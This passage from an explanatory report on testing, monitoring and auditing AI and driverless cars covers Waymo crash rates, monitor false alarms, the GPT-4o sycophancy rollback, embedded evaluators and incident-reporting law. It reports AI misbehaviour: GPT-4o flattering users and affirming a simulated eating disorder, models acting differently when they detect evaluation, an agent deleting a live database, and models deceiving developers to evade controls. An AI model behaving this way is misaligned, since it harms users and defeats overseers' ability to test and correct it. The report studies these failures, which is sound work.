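| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
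| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Human drivers' rate in San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because it depends on how the crash rate for human drivers is estimated, as the last row shows. Waymo's estimate of that rate in San Francisco is more than five times as high as the one from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used a larger urban area. Waymo's cars in San Francisco had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own method and 76% fewer by theirs.

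Part of the difference in injuries reflects occupancy rather than driving. Nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

One report, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, reached the opposite conclusion, that robotaxis might cause more serious crashes than New York's for-hire drivers do. Hunter College and Open Plans, an advocacy group, compared those drivers' record with Waymo's national record in July 2026. Gothamist reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 1.5 times the drivers' rate, but in a note on the story the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data.

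*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) replied that the San Francisco crash with the speeding Tesla made up a third of the statistical case. If each crash counted equally, leaving it out would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0. A finding that depends on one bump to a stationary car is too weak to outweigh the injury comparisons. The researchers were right to ask about professional drivers, though, because a robotaxi usually replaces a taxi driver rather than an average motorist.

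Reading the crash reports also helps show whether the self-driving car was at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). David Harkey, head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough for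 continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

### Why systems fail after passing their tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of future use, but developers have to choose their tests before they know how people will use the system. Most of Waymo's miles come from places with mild weather, and millions of dry miles in Phoenix provide little evidence of how a car will handle a flooded road. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio in 2026 after floodwater swept one of its cars away, according to The New Republic.

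Testing can miss failures caused by rare combinations of conditions, even when each condition is familiar. Suppose a system fails only when three unrelated conditions coincide, such as low sun, a detour and a hand signal from a road worker. If each occurs in one use in 100, all three coincide in one use in a million. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 1% chance of including such a case, while a billion uses would include about a thousand.

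Developers can recreate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This method yields far more information per mile than ordinary driving. But it covers only the kinds of crash that people have, and software can fail in ways that no human driver would.

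Language models are also harder to test because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, since the model could recognise those too.

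### How monitoring works

Monitoring is supposed to catch what testing missed. For a chatbot or an agent, it usually involves four steps:

1. The system logs each use, including the input, the output, the version of the model and any commands an agent ran. Without the version, staff cannot tell whether an update caused a problem.
2. Software looks through the logs for warning signs, such as a rise in complaints or an answer that resembles a known failure. If a measure crosses a set limit, the software sends an alert.
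3. Someone on duty examines the alert and decides what to do. Where a person would be too slow, the software must stop the system itself.
4. Someone with the authority to do so restores the last version that worked. The company must have kept that version and practised going back to it.

Knight Capital reached only the second step in 2012, because its staff did not treat the software's warning emails as alerts. The last step depends on who runs the system. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user at once, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded. Restoring an old version also won't recover a payment that an agent has already made.

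A staged release limits the harm a fault does before anyone notices it. The company gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a new fault affects one in 10,000 of them, and the company takes three days to notice and remove it. The fault would affect 30,000 conversations if everyone had the new version, but only 300 if 1% of users had it.

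Small stages are less useful for catching very rare faults. A fault in one conversation in 10 million would come up about ten times a day in a full release, but only once every ten days in the 1% stage. After a week there would be an even chance that it had not appeared. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, could also go unnoticed if each stage lasts only a few days.

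Carmakers deal with faults found on the road through recalls, which for a driverless car may mean only a software update. In December 2023, two driverless Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and the software in both cars wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet by mid-January and filed a recall the following month. The crashes therefore led to a repair for every car, including those that had never met a badly towed truck. But no process that relied on people reading crash reports could have prevented the second collision, because it came too soon after the first.

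### False alarms

A monitor for a rare failure will raise mostly false alarms, even if it is quite accurate. Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them contain a dangerous failure. The monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations:

- real failures flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- harmless conversations flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000

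Fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. At two minutes per alert, staff would need more than 3,300 hours to read one day's alerts. They would probably miss some of the real ones, since people often overlook rare targets.

The company can raise the alert threshold, or send each alert to a second monitor that works differently. The figures below assume that the stricter threshold catches half the failures and flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. They also assume that the second monitor is as accurate as the first and that the two make mistakes independently.

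| Arrangement | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reading time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 3,336 hours |
| One monitor, stricter threshold | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 35 hours |
| Two monitors that must agree | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 36 hours |

The second monitor is the better choice if its mistakes are independent. If it is built on a similar model, it will tend to flag the same harmless conversations, and the number of false alarms will fall much less. Designers therefore need to look for signals that fail for different reasons.

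People may also weaken a safeguard to reduce false alarms, as Uber's engineers did when they added the one-second delay to their test car's emergency response.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case of a chatbot fault that passed its tests and was discovered in use, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

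OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model then went through four kinds of check:

| Check before release | What OpenAI found | Why it did not stop the release |
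|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of skills and behaviour | Results generally looked good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reason to block the update | They dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval does not distinguish help from flattery |

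The trial with users was the check most like real use, but it had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning approval and then judged the result partly by how much approval it earned. A larger trial would have measured approval more precisely, but the result would have been just as misleading.

The testers' unease was the only warning. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the company had no sycophancy test that could block a release. OpenAI trusted the favourable data over the testers' vague impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The decision may have seemed more reasonable at the time, because testers may well have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

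OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, so it did almost no staged release beyond the earlier trial and most of its monitoring came after everyone had the new model. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of users at the time at 500 million.

Users noticed the problem quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. In one exchange recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Because this was a test, it shows how the model would respond to a person at risk, but not that it hurt anyone. There is no public count of people who acted on bad advice from the update.

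By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The change reduced the problem within hours. On Monday OpenAI started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days. The rollback worked fairly fast, but only because the fault was common and obvious enough for many users to complain. A model that gave subtly worse advice to one user in 100,000 would have drawn few complaints.

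OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a release. It had previously used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes are sensible, but the new sycophancy tests cover a fault OpenAI already knows about. OpenAI also promised to let testers' doubts block a release, which could do more because people can notice problems that nobody has written a test for.

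### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most monitors check only what a model writes or does. Researchers are also building monitors that read its internal calculations, which might reveal a problem before it appears in the output. Anthropic already runs some of these on models in public use. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that tools for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of such monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own tools favourably.

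An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second check. Suppose a monitor of outputs misses 10% of failures and a monitor of internal activity misses 40%. If their misses are independent and either can raise an alert, only 4% of failures get past both. Staff also have more false alarms to examine, because alerts come from both monitors.

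## Auditing and incident reporting: what the record shows

Developers run most tests and monitors themselves, so outsiders have to trust their account of the results. Audits are one way to check that account. Another is incident reports, from which regulators or other companies can learn what went wrong in use.

### What auditors examine

| Part examined | Typical question | Evidence needed | Case where it mattered |
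|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the records accurate, current and typical of the people affected? | The data and their origin | Idaho's disability formula |
| Model | How often does it fail, and on what? | A way to run the model on chosen inputs | GPT-4o's flattery |
| Deployment | Does it work here, with these users and safeguards? | Logs, permissions, outcomes | Epic's sepsis model in Michigan |
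| Organisation | Who can stop a release or a test, and do they? | Documents and interviews | Uber's supervision of its drivers |

An auditor who looks at one part of a system can miss a fault in another. Someone who tested only the vision software in Uber's car would not have learned that managers rarely checked on the operators. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that an evaluator who tests only the model behind an agent may miss the effect of the software around it.

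What auditors can find also depends on who they work for. Internal auditors can read source code and interview colleagues before a release, but their employer can ignore their findings. A hired firm sees only what its contract allows. Independent researchers can publish freely, but they often have access only to the finished product, so they can measure how often it fails but not find out why.

### An internal audit, step by step

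Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, set out a five-stage procedure for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. All five stages take place before release. The paper illustrates the procedure with imaginary products, including a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the booth is for, compare it with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm.
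2. **Mapping.** They list the people who build the booth and the people it affects, and interview staff about how they made their decisions.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the records that developers should have kept, such as where the training pictures came from. A missing record is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the booth fail, for example by checking whether it detects smiles equally well on people of different ages and skin colours.
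5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the aims from the first stage and agree on repairs with the developers, or advise against a release.

To decide which faults to repair first, the auditors borrow failure modes and effects analysis from engineering. In its usual form, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

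If the booth often overlooks smiles on darker faces, a team might score this fault 5 for severity, 6 for frequency and 8 for difficulty of detection, because customers would walk away. The total is 5 × 6 × 8 = 240, while a paper jam might score 2 × 8 × 1 = 16. The method draws attention to faults that nobody would report. But it can rank a rare disaster (10 × 1 × 5 = 50) below a common nuisance (4 × 5 × 5 = 100), so a team should review the most severe failures separately.

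The paper illustrates the procedure with invented products, so it offers no evidence that companies that follow it have fewer accidents.

### Whether audits change anything

The best-known evidence on auditing comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and every program did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 with two more companies and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

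| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit improved, and all three did better than Kairos and Amazon, which that audit had not tested. This suggests that public criticism sped up the repairs, but does not prove it, because Kairos and Amazon have no earlier results for comparison and the audited companies may have been improving anyway. The audited companies also knew which test they had failed, so their gains on other photographs could be smaller.

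New York City's hiring law had much less visible effect. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers who use automated tools to choose among candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

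If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks good workers, and a tool that chose at random would have ratios close to 1.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring software. They found 18, or fewer than 5%. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its software is covered, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the rule. A later state audit suggests that the city couldn't tell either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,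 while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The two audits differed in who decided whether they would happen. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no permission to send photographs to a commercial service, and they named the companies. In New York, employers, including those with the most to hide, could decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

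Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested an AI model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The paper recommends placing evaluators inside the company. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it evaluates AI models and sells monitoring tools.

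Two leading developers began doing this in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain preset categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

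On 5 November, METR published its first results under this arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for accidents because faster development leaves less time to find the faults in each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and METR received no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers can see where evidence was removed but cannot check it.

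The access still revealed a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version said it had plausibly exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

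Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. METR lists "several novel vulnerabilities" among the results. This is the most direct evidence that such audits find faults, but nobody has measured whether they prevent accidents.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task:

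| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on access |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | Only that run, in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
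| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The terms on publication are unusually detailed. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. In return, Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

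Critics think these terms are too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI saw the job as limited to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible assessment. An assessor who finds no problem in one training run can't vouch for the others, so OpenAI should not present a clean result as a verdict on all its models. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has already used that right.

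Independence is a separate problem. Anthropic compares METR's role with that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last point is the most serious, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but not what would happen if a finding were damaging enough for Anthropic to end the arrangement.

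### What the law requires

Several governments have made reporting or auditing compulsory. The laws take effect at different times:

| Law | Date | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
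| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent audit of large frontier developers every year |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Report serious incidents without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Design for human oversight; report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days |

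The three state laws cover developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. New York's applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies.

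The EU planned to apply the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026 its negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Providers will have to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The act also requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias, but in the Pakistan trial, doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still scored worse when some of the advice was wrong.

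The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare them. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
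- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

New York adopted the same definition, which leaves out most of the recorded accidents and fabrications. The Replit agent deleted a live database but injured nobody, and the thousands of invented citations in court filings caused no catastrophe. Only the last of the four categories covers an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but it requires actual harm. None of these laws would normally require a company to report an ordinary near miss.

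### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

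The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for hazards and sends out alerts. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

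The National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigated the Tempe crash, investigates serious aviation accidents. The board can demand evidence, but it cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes to manufacturers, airlines and regulators. Because many airlines fly the same aircraft models, one investigation can lead to repairs worldwide.

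That last feature suits AI well, since thousands of customers may use copies of one model. AI lacks much of the rest. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. A programmer who stops an agent just before it deletes a database has no equivalent of NASA to report to, and a company that voluntarily reports a near miss gets no protection in return. Independent investigators have no general right to see a chatbot developer's logs. The public account of the Replit deletion came from the user and the company's chief executive, whereas investigators of the Tempe crash had data from the car.

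Some obstacles would remain even if governments copied aviation's institutions. People notice when an aircraft crashes, but an AI system can give bad advice for months without anyone connecting it to the harm. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, automated monitors missed 38.3% of incidents or reported them only after people had. Evidence may also be scattered among a model's developer, a cloud provider and the business that built the final product. Keeping every conversation would help investigators, but it would create a large store of private information.

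What counts as one AI incident is also unclear. If a faulty update causes an AI system to give bad medical advice to 10,000 people, a database could record one fault or 10,000 harms. Aviation seldom has this problem because an aircraft accident happens at a particular place and time.

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published policies of 11 developers. Eight clearly described rewards for people who report security flaws, but only six clearly described a channel for users to report problems. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The developers may do more than they publish.

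Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event happens or whether it is becoming more common. Such reports are useful for discovering hazards, but to find out whether a repair worked, investigators still need data on every flight or, for AI, every use of a model.

### Cost, formality and secrecy

Companies object that audits and reports cost too much. The METR study at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks), which is trivial for a leading AI developer but could be a heavy burden for a small firm. New York addresses this by exempting developers below a revenue threshold. Agencies also have to read the reports, and if companies had to report every near miss, the serious ones could be overlooked. Sidhu and colleagues propose a short first report that marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown, with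 details to follow if necessary. This would reduce the work without discarding minor events that might turn out to share a cause.

Audits may also become a formality, as New York City's experience suggests. Cotra (2026) raises a deeper problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Accountants check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might escape control. An annual certificate could therefore give false assurance. This is less of a problem for narrower questions, such as whether a face-analysis program works on darker-skinned women or whether an agent can get past a monitor. Auditors can answer those now, and a second test can show whether the company fixed the fault. Illinois's audits will be more useful if they include such questions.

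The hardest conflict is over what developers may keep secret. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. It justifies keeping some evidence from the public, but not letting the developer alone decide what to withhold. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full report and rule on disputed redactions, much as aviation investigators see data that they never publish. At OpenAI, the board committee that receives Transluce's full findings partly fills this role, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support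 the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.
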